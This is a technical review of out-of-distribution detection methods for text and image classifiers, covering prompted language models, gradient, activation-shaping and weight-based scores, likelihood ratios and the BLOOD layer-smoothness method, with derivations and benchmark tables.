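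Marín's November 2026 comparison includes six newer hosted models from Anthropic's Claude 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 families. None returned a score for each option, so Marín had to use the confidence that each model stated in its answer. A team that uses such a model as its classifier may therefore have only a label and a stated confidence, and neither can replace the class probabilities needed to calculate entropy.

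### Asking a language model directly

A language model can also serve as the detector. The user lists the classes in a prompt and asks whether the input fits any of them. This requires only a description of each class, with no ID examples or access to the original classifier.

Marín gave the six hosted models 900 texts, each with 4 to 9 options plus "None of these". One of the listed options was correct for half the texts, and "None of these" was correct for the rest. The first of the three tests mixed everyday requests with support tickets. The other two used support tickets, and Marín created the "None of these" cases either by removing the ticket's own queue from the options or by replacing the ticket with a film review or newsgroup post. A confident mistake means choosing another option with at least 90% stated confidence when "None of these" is correct.

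| Test | Correct decisions, all six models | Confident mistakes, Claude models | Confident mistakes, GPT models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests and tickets | 88.7–93.7% | 0.7–2.0% | 8.7–11.3% |
| Tickets, correct queue removed | 16.0–21.0% | 0.7–4.7% | 52.7–66.0% |
| Tickets, unrelated text added | 62.3–69.7% | 0% | 2.7–4.0% |

The models did badly on the near-OOD case in the second row. The best model rejected at most 42% of the tickets whose queue was missing, even if every correct decision is counted as a "None of these". The task is hard because the remaining queues are close neighbours of the deleted one. The Claude models rarely made confident mistakes, but they too mostly chose a wrong queue instead of rejecting the ticket, and stated less confidence in it. For a system that acts on stated confidence, this is still a large practical difference between the two families.

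Rejection also depends on the wording of the prompt. In *Reject or Not?*, Men, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 11,913 Chinese utterances recorded by smart-home devices. With a general prompt, GPT-5-Chat accepted 83.5% of valid commands and rejected 54.4% of unreasonable ones, such as setting an air conditioner to 40°C. With a prompt the researchers had optimised, it accepted 94.4% of valid commands but rejected only 36.7% of unreasonable ones. Its overall accuracy with the second prompt was about 90%, lower than that of a system that never rejects anything, because 95% of the utterances in the dataset should be accepted.

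Small fine-tuned classifiers can still compete with prompted language models at detecting out-of-scope utterances. Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025), in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, compared three open language models, prompted without examples, with BERT fine-tuned on ten examples per intent. They measured detection by F1, which combines the share of flagged utterances that are out of scope with the share of out-of-scope utterances caught. On dialogue from television shows, BERT scored 49.4% and the best language model 38.7%. On conversations with a hospital robot, the figures were 40.7% and 35.9%. However, BERT classified only 10.5% of the in-scope television utterances correctly, probably because it rejected so many of them, while DeepSeek-R1 70B, the best of the language models at that task, classified 41.2% correctly.

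With some ID data, a language model can learn to reject more reliably. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) used real requests to a deployed booking system with 42 intents. They showed Llama 3.1-8B the three intents that a smaller classifier considered most likely, and asked it to choose one or declare the request out of scope. Before fine-tuning, it caught 40.3% of out-of-scope requests. They then fine-tuned it on five in-scope requests per intent. Each request appeared in one training example with its correct intent and in another with three wrong intents, where the right answer was "out of scope". Fine-tuning raised the detection rate to 69.8%, and about half of the requests the model flagged were out of scope both before and after.

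A language model prompted in this way checks whether a listed class fits the input, which is a narrower test than whether the input resembles the classifier's training data. Given a book review and the options "positive" and "negative", it will probably choose one, even if the classifier was trained only on film reviews.

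## What do the weights add when there is no training data?

Someone who downloads a classifier can see its weights and every intermediate value it computes between the text and the logits. Several detectors use this extra access without needing any examples. On text classifiers, detectors that use dropout, gradients or the last layer have so far done little better than scores computed from the outputs, and sometimes worse.

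Jelenić and colleagues tested three of them. They fine-tuned RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each of eight classification datasets, from film reviews to patents, and used a large, varied collection of news sentences as OOD data. The table gives AUROC averaged over the eight datasets.

| Score | Needs | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | Outputs | 78.5% | 80.3% |
| Entropy | Outputs | 79.3% | 81.2% |
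| Energy | Outputs | 83.4% | 82.0% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Weights | 80.0% | 81.5% |
| Gradient norm | Weights | 78.7% | 79.9% |
| ASH | Weights | 80.3% | 77.7% |

Energy, which needs only the logits, has the highest mean of the six on both models.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout sets a random share of a network's activations to zero at each training step, typically 10% in BERT-style models, to keep the network from depending on any one of them. Developers normally switch it off after training, so the same text always gets the same probabilities. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs each text through the model many times, with different activations set to zero each time. The OOD score is the entropy of the average probabilities.

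The repeated passes measure how much the prediction changes when dropout removes parts of the network, which a single output cannot show. Suppose a film review and a patent abstract both get a probability of 0.95 for "positive" with dropout off. With dropout on, the review stays at 0.95, while the patent gets 0.95 in half the passes and 0.25 in the other half. The patent's average is then 0.60, which has an entropy of 0.67, compared with 0.20 for the review.

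This score still mixes disagreement with ambiguity. A review that gets 0.5 on every pass has an entropy of 0.69, higher than the patent's, even though the passes agree. Subtracting the mean entropy of the individual passes would fix this, giving the ambiguous review a score of 0 and the patent 0.29. Jelenić and colleagues used the plain entropy of the average.

The method makes 30 passes per text, which takes thirty times the computing of ordinary entropy, but it scored only 0.7 points higher on RoBERTa and 0.3 on ELECTRA. A likely reason is that every pass uses the same fine-tuned weights with a few activations removed, so the passes tend to make the same overconfident mistakes.

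### Gradient norm

During training, the gradient of the loss determines how much each weight changes. A gradient-norm detector treats the predicted class as the correct label, computes the gradient for that label, and uses the gradient's length as the OOD score. The idea is that a familiar input should call for only small changes to the weights.

For the classification head, the score reduces to a simple formula. Let h be the representation, W the head's weight matrix and b its biases, so that the logits are z = Wh + b. If k is the predicted class, the loss is L = −log p_k. Differentiating the softmax gives

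∂L/∂z = p − e

where p is the vector of probabilities and e has a 1 for class k and 0 for every other class. The weight W_ij multiplies h_j and contributes only to logit i, so

∂L/∂W_ij = (p_i − e_i) h_j

Squaring these terms and adding them up separates the two factors:

‖∂L/∂W‖ = √(Σ_i (p_i − e_i)² × Σ_j h_j²) = ‖p − e‖ · ‖h‖

The factor ‖p − e‖ depends only on the probabilities. With two classes it equals √2 (1 − p_k), which ranks inputs exactly as maximum probability does. The gradient therefore adds one number to the outputs, the length of h, which an ordinary forward pass already provides.

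Jelenić and colleagues took the gradient one layer earlier, where the formula is longer, but their results fit this account. On the two binary datasets, the AUROCs of gradient norm and maximum probability differed by at most 0.4 points with either model.

The length of h can also make the detector less accurate. Image classifiers tend to produce longer representations for ID inputs, but ‖p − e‖ is smaller for them, so the two factors partly cancel. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) introduced GradNorm, which avoids this by using the gradient of the divergence between the probabilities and a uniform distribution. Its score is the length of h multiplied by the distance of the probabilities from uniform. Both factors are larger for ID inputs, so a large gradient indicates an ID input.

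Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, tested whether the gradients themselves help. They used three small image datasets, treating each in turn as ID data and the other two as OOD data. The best of seven gradient scores had a mean AUROC of 92.6%, while two scores computed from the probabilities alone reached 93.3% and 93.5%. Taking gradients through the whole network instead of only the last layer lowered GradNorm's AUROC from 90.6% to 89.2%.

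On ImageNet, the length of h did help. Energy alone had a mean AUROC of 82.7%, which rose to 87.9% when Igoe and colleagues multiplied it by the length. GradNorm had 86.4%. They concluded that GradNorm works because it combines the representation with the outputs, and that the gradient has no special value. Another of their scores combined the length with a factor that is larger for OOD inputs. It reached only 69.4%, compared with 79.9% for the factor alone, as one would expect if the length is smaller for OOD inputs.

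This benefit may not carry over to Transformers, because layer normalisation limits how much the feature vector's length, ‖h‖, can vary. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales each token's vector to give its entries a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Before the learned scale and shift, every vector with 768 entries has a length of √768, or about 27.7. If the head receives the layer's output directly, ‖h‖ is nearly constant. Common implementations of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers insert one more small layer before the head, which lets the length vary again.

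### Activation shaping

ASH alters the representation before the head turns it into logits. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that representations contain far more detail than classification requires, and that removing most of it makes OOD inputs easier to detect. Their method has four steps:

1. Find the value below which a chosen share of the representation's entries lie, for example 90%.
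2. Set every entry below that value to zero.
3. Leave the other entries unchanged (ASH-P), replace them all with the same positive constant (ASH-B), or multiply them by exp(s₁/s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the sums of the entries before and after step 2 (ASH-S).
4. Pass the result to the head and compute the energy from the new logits.

For example, given the representation (5, 3, 1, 1, 0), ASH-S sets the lowest 60% of entries to zero, which reduces the sum from 10 to 8. It then multiplies the remaining entries by exp(10/8) ≈ 3.49, which gives (17.5, 10.5, 0, 0, 0).

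The gains on convolutional image networks were large. With ResNet-50 and ImageNet, the energy score alone had a mean AUROC of 86.2% on four OOD datasets. ASH-P raised it to 89.0% and ASH-S to 95.1%, so most of the improvement came from the rescaling. ASH-S also reduced FPR95 from 58.4% to 22.8%.

These steps suit networks that end in a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. In such networks, the entries that ASH removes are close to zero, and the sum of all entries measures total activity. After layer normalisation, a representation has both positive and negative entries, so removing the lowest 90% deletes the most strongly negative ones, which may matter as much to the logits as the strongly positive ones. Before the learned scale and shift, the entries also add up to zero, so s₁ = 0, exp(s₁/s₂) = 1, and the rescaling has no effect.

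ASH does fail on image Transformers. *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) tests three versions on the widely used ViT-B/16 and reports AUROCs of 20.3% for ASH-P, 49.1% for ASH-B and 16.5% for ASH-S, all worse than guessing (50%). Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, also attribute the failure to layer normalisation.

The damage was smaller on text classifiers. Compared with plain energy, ASH-S lowered mean AUROC by 3.1 points on RoBERTa and 4.4 on ELECTRA. The effect varied by dataset. With RoBERTa, AUROC rose from 75.8% to 79.3% when the task was separating subjective from objective sentences, but fell from 96.3% to 90.4% when it was classifying questions. A user without examples cannot tell in advance whether ASH-S will raise or lower AUROC.

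The classifier's training also affects how well detectors work. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, detectors that rely on particular activation patterns lost more accuracy than geometric ones on networks trained with strong regularisation, such as blending pairs of training images. Such regularisation compresses the representations.

### The head's weights as a trace of the training data

Training turns the rows of W, one per class, and the ID representations towards each other, so a row can serve as a rough prototype of its class when no examples are available. The logit for class k combines the length of the representation with its direction:

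z_k = ‖w_k‖ · ‖h‖ · cos α_k + b_k

where w_k is the row for class k and α_k is the angle between w_k and h. With a row of length 1 and no bias, a representation of length 10 at a cosine of 0.4 produces a logit of 4, and so does one of length 5 at a cosine of 0.8. The weights make it possible to separate these two cases.

Begon and Geurts turned the parts of this formula into separate OOD scores, including the negative length of h and one minus the cosine for the predicted class. Length alone did badly. With a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with OOD images from Tiny ImageNet, length had an AUROC of 80.2%, compared with 87.1% for maximum probability and 88.4% for the cosine score.

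A variant of the angle that uses only the entries where w_k is positive did much better on ImageNet. Its average rank among 20 detectors was between 3.1 and 5.1, depending on the network, compared with 11.6 to 13.4 for maximum probability. Begon and Geurts justify the variant by noting that ReLU networks produce no negative activations, but this reason doesn't apply to most Transformers.

Begon and Geurts also found a way to combine scores without data. Adding scores with different scales requires a typical mean and spread for each, which normally come from ID examples. They estimated these from images of random noise instead. The combined score usually ranked second, behind a detector that had been given both ID and OOD examples. Something similar should be possible for text using random tokens, although these may give worse estimates of the scores' scales.

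ClaFR uses all the rows of W together. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, assume that the directions most important to the head are also those in which ID representations mostly lie. The algorithm is short:

1. Divide h by its length, so that it has length 1.
2. Apply singular value decomposition to W. This yields a set of perpendicular directions in the space of representations, each with a singular value that measures how strongly W responds to it.
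3. Keep the directions with the largest singular values, until these make up 90% of the total.
4. Project h onto the directions kept, and measure the length of the projection.

A short projection means that much of h lies outside the directions kept, so the OOD score is the negative of the projection's length. Users can carry out steps 2 and 3 once in advance. The remaining steps took about 0.012 milliseconds per image, compared with 8.26 milliseconds for a nearest-neighbour search through the training data.

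The table shows mean results on five OOD datasets with ImageNet as ID data.

| Detector | ResNet-50 AUROC | ResNet-50 FPR95 | MobileNet AUROC | MobileNet FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 82.0% | 58.0% | 73.3% | 78.1% |
| Energy | 86.0% | 50.8% | 75.0% | 71.5% |
| ASH-P | 86.5% | 48.8% | 82.9% | 56.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.9% | 49.9% | 81.9% | 56.2% |
| ClaFR | 89.3% | 41.8% | 83.6% | 54.2% |

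ClaFR came first in every column, but the comparison favours it in two ways. Wang and colleagues describe ASH-P as the best version of ASH, whereas Djurisic and colleagues found it the weakest of the three. The ResNet-50 was trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls representations of the same class together and so probably helps ClaFR, which looks for a few shared directions. Both networks are convolutional, like those in the CIFAR tests.

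The number of classes limits ClaFR. An ImageNet head has 1,000 rows, so it can span up to 1,000 of ResNet-50's 2,048 dimensions. A two-class text classifier has two rows and therefore spans at most 2 of 768 dimensions, or 0.3%. Training also pushes the two rows in opposite directions, because with two classes p₁ − e₁ = −(p₂ − e₂). If they end up exactly opposite, W has a single direction, and without biases the length of the projection is proportional to

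|z₁ − z₂| / ‖h‖

When ‖h‖ is constant, this ranks inputs exactly as maximum probability does. ClaFR would then accept a confidently classified restaurant review as readily as maximum probability would.

Having more classes helps, but for any number of classes, the logits and the head's weights still determine the projection of h onto the directions of W. Once the head's weights are known, ClaFR's score, the angle and the gradient norm can therefore be computed from the logits and ‖h‖. This is also true of the data-free version of *WeiPer* (Granz, Heurich and Landgraf, 2024), which adds random vectors to the rows of W many times and averages the maximum probability over the results. These vectors have no preferred direction, so with enough repetitions their effect depends only on the logits and ‖h‖.

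The rest of the representation does contain useful information. Yang and colleagues removed the part of h that lies along the predicted class's row of W. What remained pointed in a similar direction for ID images of the same class, but not for OOD images. W does not contain that direction, so they estimated it from about 13 training images per class on ImageNet.

### Statistics in normalisation layers

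The model files of many convolutional networks also include statistics from the training data. Batch-normalisation layers use these means and standard deviations, estimated during training, to standardise each channel of activations. Begon and Geurts measured how far an input's own statistics differ from the stored ones. With a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, one such score detected random noise with an AUROC of 100%, but its AUROC on Tiny ImageNet was 34.2%, worse than guessing.

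BERT-style models have no equivalent because they use layer normalisation, which computes a mean and variance from each token's own vector and then discards them. The model file keeps only the layer's learned scale and shift, which are trained to reduce the loss and don't describe typical inputs. Given the result on Tiny ImageNet, the lack of stored statistics probably makes near-OOD detection only slightly worse.

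### Comparing a model with its public base

The difference between a fine-tuned model and its public pre-trained base reflects the task data. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use this difference with models that generate text. Such a model assigns a likelihood to any text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. The OOD score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' likelihoods:

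log p_base(x) − log p_fine-tuned(x)

Suppose the base model gives both a contract and a recipe a log-likelihood of −300. A version fine-tuned on legal documents might give the contract −240 and the recipe −310. Subtracting the fine-tuned model's log-likelihood from the base model's gives a score of −60 for the contract and 10 for the recipe, so the recipe is more likely to be OOD.

The ratio removes effects unrelated to the task, such as the effect of length. With newsgroup posts as ID data and short film reviews as OOD data, likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.8%, because short texts tend to have higher likelihoods. The ratio reached 100% with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Near-OOD requests to a voice assistant were harder to detect, and the ratio had an AUROC of 91.7% and an FPR95 of 38.4%. A detector that used the class labels of the training data had an AUROC of 98.2% and an FPR95 of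 9.2%.

In those tests, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the models themselves. They also tested models that other people had fine-tuned, which is closer to the situation of someone using a third-party model. The ID data were questions from each model's field, and the OOD data came from three general question sets. Because the questions were short, the researchers also had the fine-tuned model write an answer and computed the ratio for the answer. The table gives AUROC.

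| Model | OOD questions | Question only | Answer only | Answer given the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath (mathematics) | SQuAD 2.0 | 21.4% | 63.8% | 73.9% |
| MetaMath (mathematics) | BoolQ | 13.0% | 61.4% | 75.1% |
| MetaMath (mathematics) | PIQA | 96.8% | 92.1% | 98.8% |
| law-chat (law) | SQuAD 2.0 | 24.6% | 90.8% | 39.2% |
| law-chat (law) | BoolQ | 38.7% | 88.8% | 13.1% |
| law-chat (law) | PIQA | 92.4% | 99.2% | 0.5% |

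The answer-only ratio was the only one that stayed above 50% throughout. Conditioning on the question gave the best results for the mathematics model and the worst for the law model on two of the three question sets. A user without data could not discover this, so the answer-only version is the safer choice, even though its FPR95 for the mathematics model on BoolQ was 85.8%.

The method also assumes that the base model gives OOD texts a reasonable likelihood. On text-message spam, which often contains deliberate misspellings, the ratio had an AUROC of 86.6%, while likelihood alone reached 96.0%. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) criticises the assumption that the base model covers every anomaly, and calls such methods computationally prohibitive. "Prohibitive" is too strong for a team that already runs a large language model, since the score needs one more forward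 pass through a model of the same size. It is fairer for a team whose classifier has only 110 million parameters.

BERT-style classifiers cannot use the ratio directly because they don't compute a likelihood for a whole text. A detector can still run the same input through the base and fine-tuned encoders and measure how far its representation has moved. Jelenić and colleagues did this to study fine-tuning, not to build a detector. They report how often an ID input's representation moved further than an OOD input's, which is the AUROC of a detector that treats small movements as a sign of OOD data. For the last layer, this AUROC averages 82.9% over their eight datasets for ELECTRA, slightly above energy's 82.0%, but only 54.4% for RoBERTa. On four of the datasets, RoBERTa's figure was below 50%, so OOD representations had usually moved further than ID ones.

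## How can the path through the layers reveal unfamiliar input?

Most of the detectors described so far use the end of the network: the logits, the last representation or the head's weights. BLOOD instead measures how sensitive each layer's output is to small changes in that layer's input, and gives a higher OOD score when the layers are more sensitive.

### Why familiar inputs might pass through more smoothly

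Jelenić and colleagues suggest that training smooths the steps from syntax in a Transformer's lower layers to meaning in its upper ones, but only for the kind of input the model is trained on. An OOD text doesn't fit the learned steps, so the layers should transform it less smoothly. They expected the difference to be largest in the upper layers, because those layers group inputs by features that matter to the task, while lower-layer features such as syntax are useful for almost any text.

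A layer's transformation is smooth at a given representation if almost identical vectors near it come out almost identical, and sharp if they come out far apart. Under the hypothesis, a tiny change to a review's representation in a film-review classifier should make little difference in the next layer, while the same change to a patent's representation should make a larger one.

### Turning sensitivity into a number

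Let h_l be an input's representation after layer l, which is a vector of 768 numbers in the models they tested, and let f_(l+1) be the function that the next layer applies to it. The Jacobian J_l is a matrix that describes how small changes in the layer's input affect its output. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes when input j changes:

J_ij = ∂(f_(l+1))_i / ∂(h_l)_j

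BLOOD squares every entry and adds up the results. The sum is the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian:

φ_l(x) = ‖J_l‖² = Σ_i Σ_j J_ij²

The Jacobian of a layer with two inputs and two outputs might be A = [[1, 2], [0, 3]], written row by row. Raising the second input by 0.01 then raises the first output by about 0.02 and the second by about 0.03. The squared Frobenius norm is 1 + 4 + 0 + 9 = 14.

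BLOOD measures how much a layer amplifies small differences, which is not quite the everyday meaning of "smooth". A layer that multiplied every vector by ten would have no kinks or jumps, but its φ would be 100 times that of a layer that left every vector unchanged.

Jelenić and colleagues connect their definition to the Lipschitz constant, which limits the distance between a function's outputs relative to the distance between its inputs. That connection depends on the spectral norm, which measures the stretch in the most sensitive direction, but their definition uses the Frobenius norm, which combines all directions. They justify this by noting that all matrix norms are equivalent, which means only that each stays within a constant factor of the others. For a 768 × 768 matrix the factor is √768, or about 27.7, so the two norms could rank inputs differently. In practice, they use the Frobenius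 norm because it is easier to estimate.

Computing a 768 × 768 Jacobian exactly is slow. It has 589,824 entries, and forward-mode automatic differentiation, the usual software technique for such derivatives, produces one column at a time, so each input would need 768 passes through every layer.

### Estimating the norm with random vectors

BLOOD avoids the full matrix by testing the layer in random directions. It draws two random vectors, v for the layer's input and w for its output. The product Jv describes how the output changes when the input moves in the direction v, and wᵀJv measures how much of that change lies along w. BLOOD squares this number and averages it over M pairs of vectors:

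φ̂_l(x) = (1/M) Σ_m (w_mᵀ J_l v_m)²

The estimate is unbiased, which means that it equals φ_l on average. The entries of v and w need to be independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Writing out the product and squaring it gives

(wᵀJv)² = Σ_i Σ_j Σ_a Σ_b J_ij J_ab w_i w_a v_j v_b

Because v and w are independent of each other, the average of each term is J_ij J_ab · E[w_i w_a] · E[v_j v_b]. The average of w_i w_a is 1 when i = a and 0 otherwise, and the same is true of v_j v_b when j = b. Only the terms with i = a and j = b remain, so

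E[(wᵀJv)²] = Σ_i Σ_j J_ij² = ‖J‖²

We can check this with the matrix A from the example. Let every entry of v and w be 1 or −1 with equal probability, which satisfies both conditions.

| v | Av | w | wᵀAv | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (1, 1) | 6 | 36 |
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | (−1, −3) | (1, 1) | −4 | 16 |
| (1, −1) | (−1, −3) | (1, −1) | 2 | 4 |

The other twelve combinations only flip the sign of v, w or both, so they give the same four squares. The average is (36 + 0 + 16 + 4) / 4 = 14, as it should be.

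Single estimates vary widely, here from 0 to 36. Jelenić and colleagues draw the entries from a normal distribution and use 50 pairs for each transition between layers. With these settings, the standard error of φ̂ ranges from about 20% of the true value, if the layer stretches all directions about equally, to about 40%, if it stretches only one. This noise makes the ranking of inputs less reliable when their true scores are close.

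Much of the noise comes from w, which a user can leave out. Forward-mode differentiation already produces the whole vector Jv, whose squared length is also an unbiased estimate of ‖J‖². In the example it is 18 for the first v and 10 for the second, which again average 14 but vary much less. With 50 normal vectors and a 768 × 768 Jacobian, the standard error falls to between 0.7% and 20%. Jelenić and colleagues prove this result too and recommend the estimate where Jv is easy to compute, but they define BLOOD using both vectors.

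They apply the estimator only to the vector of the CLS token. The other words still affect the result, because they influence how each layer transforms the CLS vector. There are two variants. BLOOD_M is the mean over all transitions and BLOOD_L uses only the last one:

BLOOD_M = (1/(L − 1)) Σ_l φ̂_l(x), for l from 1 to L − 1

BLOOD_L = φ̂_(L−1)(x)

BLOOD_M weights all transitions equally without first putting their values on a common scale, so a few layers with large Jacobians can dominate the score. BLOOD_L was more often the better detector, as expected from the hypothesis about upper layers. Jelenić and colleagues also tested a version that learns a weight for each layer, but fitting the weights requires OOD examples.

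### What is the last transformation?

The paper does not make entirely clear which transformation BLOOD_L measures. By the paper's definitions, BLOOD_L is based on the Jacobian of the last function, f_L, which turns the final representation into logits, so it would measure the classification head. But the discussion of the results treats the last transformation as part of the encoder and attributes BLOOD_L's success with ELECTRA to how much fine-tuning changes the last layer.

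The difference matters because a purely linear head has the same Jacobian for every input. If the logits are z = Wh + b, changing h by a small amount δ changes them by Wδ, whatever the value of h. The Jacobian is always W, so φ is the same for a film review and a patent, and their scores differ only through random error. The AUROC would then be about 50%.

Common implementations are not purely linear, because of the extra layer mentioned earlier. A forum thread, *What is the purpose of the additional dense layer in classification heads?*, quotes the code for the RoBERTa head in Hugging Face Transformers, the library that Jelenić and colleagues used. The extra layer ends in a tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and passes the result to the final matrix:

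z = W₂ tanh(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The Jacobian of this head is W₂DW₁, where D is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 − tanh²(a_i) and a_i is the i-th entry of W₁h + b₁. The Jacobian now depends on the input. When a_i is 0, the entry in D is 1, but when a_i is 2, the tanh curve is almost flat and the entry is only 0.07. An input that makes many of the a_i large in absolute value therefore gets a low φ.

If BLOOD_L measures this head, its success has a simpler possible explanation than a natural progression between abstractions. Fine-tuning may push ID inputs towards the flat parts of the tanh curve, where small changes have little effect on the head's output. The score could still provide information that confidence doesn't. With ELECTRA and Yelp reviews as the OOD data, BLOOD_L performed better than chance, while maximum probability performed worse.

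The image experiments give some evidence that BLOOD_L measures the head. Jelenić and colleagues tested two convolutional networks, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, which end in a single linear layer, whose Jacobian is constant. A constant Jacobian would give an AUROC of 50%, and BLOOD_L was within half a point of that in six of the eight combinations of network, ID data and OOD data. In the other two, both with ResNet-34 and photographs of bean plants as OOD data, the AUROC was 14.2% and 23.5%, which a constant Jacobian cannot explain.

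Jelenić and colleagues explain the ResNet results differently. They trained these networks from scratch, so most of the learning happened in lower layers, and they think the last layer therefore often worked against detection. This could explain the two very low results, but not six values so close to 50%. BLOOD_M, which includes the earlier layers, had AUROCs between 78% and 87% on the same networks.

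BLOOD_L worked well on a Vision Transformer (ViT), with AUROCs from 89% to 99.6%. This result fits either reading, because a standard ViT applies layer normalisation between its last block and its linear head. Normalisation divides by the spread of the vector's entries, so the Jacobian of the combined step varies with the input.

Implementers of BLOOD_L can check the choice by computing the exact Jacobian for two different inputs. If the results are identical, the transformation is linear and the score is useless, so it is better to use the step between the last two encoder layers. The exact calculation takes little compute for a head because reverse-mode differentiation produces the Jacobian one row at a time, with one row per class. A sentiment classifier needs only two backward passes through the head, fewer than the 50 random probes.

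### Does fine-tuning smooth the ID region?

The hypothesis is that training causes the difference in smoothness. Jelenić and colleagues tested this by comparing each model before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changed the upper layers' representations of the training texts much more than the lower layers', and the gap in smoothness between ID and OOD texts was larger in the layers that changed more. BLOOD_L also rose with the size of the distribution shift. It was lowest on the training data, slightly higher on ID test data, much higher on near-OOD texts and highest on far-OOD texts.

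They also expected fine-tuning to move the representations of ID texts further than those of OOD texts. Training would then smooth the region where ID inputs lie and leave the rest as sharp as before. The results differ widely between datasets, which the last-layer averages given earlier don't show. The table shows how often a random ID text moved further than a random OOD text, averaged over all layers. The difficulty column gives an estimate of how much information is needed to learn the task, scaled so that the hardest dataset is 1.

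| ID dataset | Classes | Difficulty | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentiment) | 2 | 0.39 | 66.9% | 82.1% |
| Subjectivity | 2 | 0.15 | 78.8% | 77.4% |
| AG News | 4 | 0.28 | 73.3% | 81.3% |
| TREC (questions) | 6 | 0.14 | 90.6% | 99.9% |
| BigPatent | 9 | 1.00 | 56.0% | 93.4% |
| Amazon reviews | 12 | 0.32 | 52.5% | 82.2% |
| MovieGenre | 15 | 0.65 | 34.4% | 83.9% |
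| 20 Newsgroups | 20 | 0.75 | 40.9% | 79.1% |

ELECTRA matches the expectation on every dataset. RoBERTa matches it on the first four, but on MovieGenre and 20 Newsgroups the OOD texts usually moved further. The BigPatent figure is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 29.5 points over five training runs.

Jelenić and colleagues write that RoBERTa's results on the last four datasets "contradict our initial expectation". They suggest that RoBERTa found these tasks hard to fit and needed larger changes to its weights, which smoothed the transformations of ID texts but, as a side effect, sharpened those of OOD texts. BLOOD would still work because both effects would widen the gap between the two groups. As evidence, they cite plots of RoBERTa's BLOOD scores on Amazon reviews, where the OOD texts have sharper transformations after fine-tuning than before.

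This explanation came after the results and makes the theory harder to test. If ID texts move further, the explanation is that training smoothed the ID region. If OOD texts move as far or further, the explanation is that training also sharpened the OOD region. Either outcome is consistent with BLOOD working. Movement is also an indirect measure of smoothness. If fine-tuning added the same vector to every representation in a layer, all of them would move, but the Jacobians for the step into that layer would stay the same.

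The explanation also doesn't account for why only RoBERTa was affected. ELECTRA's F1 scores on the four harder datasets were within 1.3 points of RoBERTa's, yet its ID texts still moved further. The measure of difficulty also doesn't separate the two groups of datasets, since SST-2 is harder than Amazon reviews by this measure, yet RoBERTa behaved as expected on SST-2. The number of classes separates them better, because the four unexpected results come from the four datasets with the most classes.

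In the best test of this explanation, Jelenić and colleagues simplified BigPatent, Amazon reviews and MovieGenre to two classes each and fine-tuned the models again. If difficulty had caused the sharpening, ID texts should now move further than OOD texts, and BLOOD should lose some of its advantage. The first prediction held clearly for RoBERTa, where the figures rose from 56.0% to 94.6%, from 52.5% to 91.8% and from 34.4% to 86.8%. The second held in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, where the AUROC of BLOOD_L fell.

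The sizes of these changes don't fit the explanation as well as their direction does. RoBERTa's largest change in movement was on MovieGenre, but BLOOD_L's AUROC there fell by only 0.5 points. The largest fall in AUROC, 25 points, was for ELECTRA on BigPatent, where ID texts had already moved further 93.4% of the time before the simplification. The result on simplified BigPatent had a standard deviation of 16 points across training runs. The simplified datasets were also smaller. Two-class BigPatent had 7,410 training texts instead of 20,792, so the model made about a third as many updates over the same ten passes through the data. Less training could change how far representations move even if the task were no easier.

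Jelenić and colleagues also report that BLOOD_M's advantage over maximum probability is larger on more difficult datasets, with correlations of 0.79 for RoBERTa and 0.73 for ELECTRA. Part of the reason may be that maximum probability performs worse on those datasets. They point out that difficult datasets contain more ambiguous ID texts, which maximum probability misclassifies as OOD.

There is therefore good evidence that layers in these models tend to transform ID texts more smoothly than OOD texts, but weaker evidence for why. The first version of the paper, from October 2023, proposed the hypothesis for deep networks in general and left a theoretical framework to future work. The published version limits the hypothesis to Transformers.

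### Choosing which layers to use

A user without examples cannot tell which layers separate ID and OOD inputs well. BLOOD_L avoids this choice by always using the last transition. Work on other detectors suggests that the best layer varies. *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* finds that the last layer is rarely the best for text when the detector measures distances in representation space. Results are far better when an oracle that knows the right answers chooses the layer. In practice, the paper's method combines the scores of all layers without supervision, though the distances still require ID examples.

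*Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that some hidden layers of a ResNet-18 also consistently detected OOD images better than its logits, again with an oracle choosing the layer. Early layers, which respond to edges and simple textures, seemed useful when the style of the images changed but the classes did not. The best layer varied with the kind of shift, so choosing it without OOD data remained difficult.

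De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, use unlabelled ID images to make the choice. They mainly study CLIP, giving it a short text for each class. Their method works as follows:

1. Pass each intermediate representation through CLIP's final projection, and compare it with the class texts as if it came from the last layer.
2. Record the highest class probability at each layer.
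3. For each candidate set of layers, which must include the last one, average these probabilities.
4. Compute the averages for a sample of ID images, sort them into a histogram, and choose the set of layers whose histogram has the lowest entropy.

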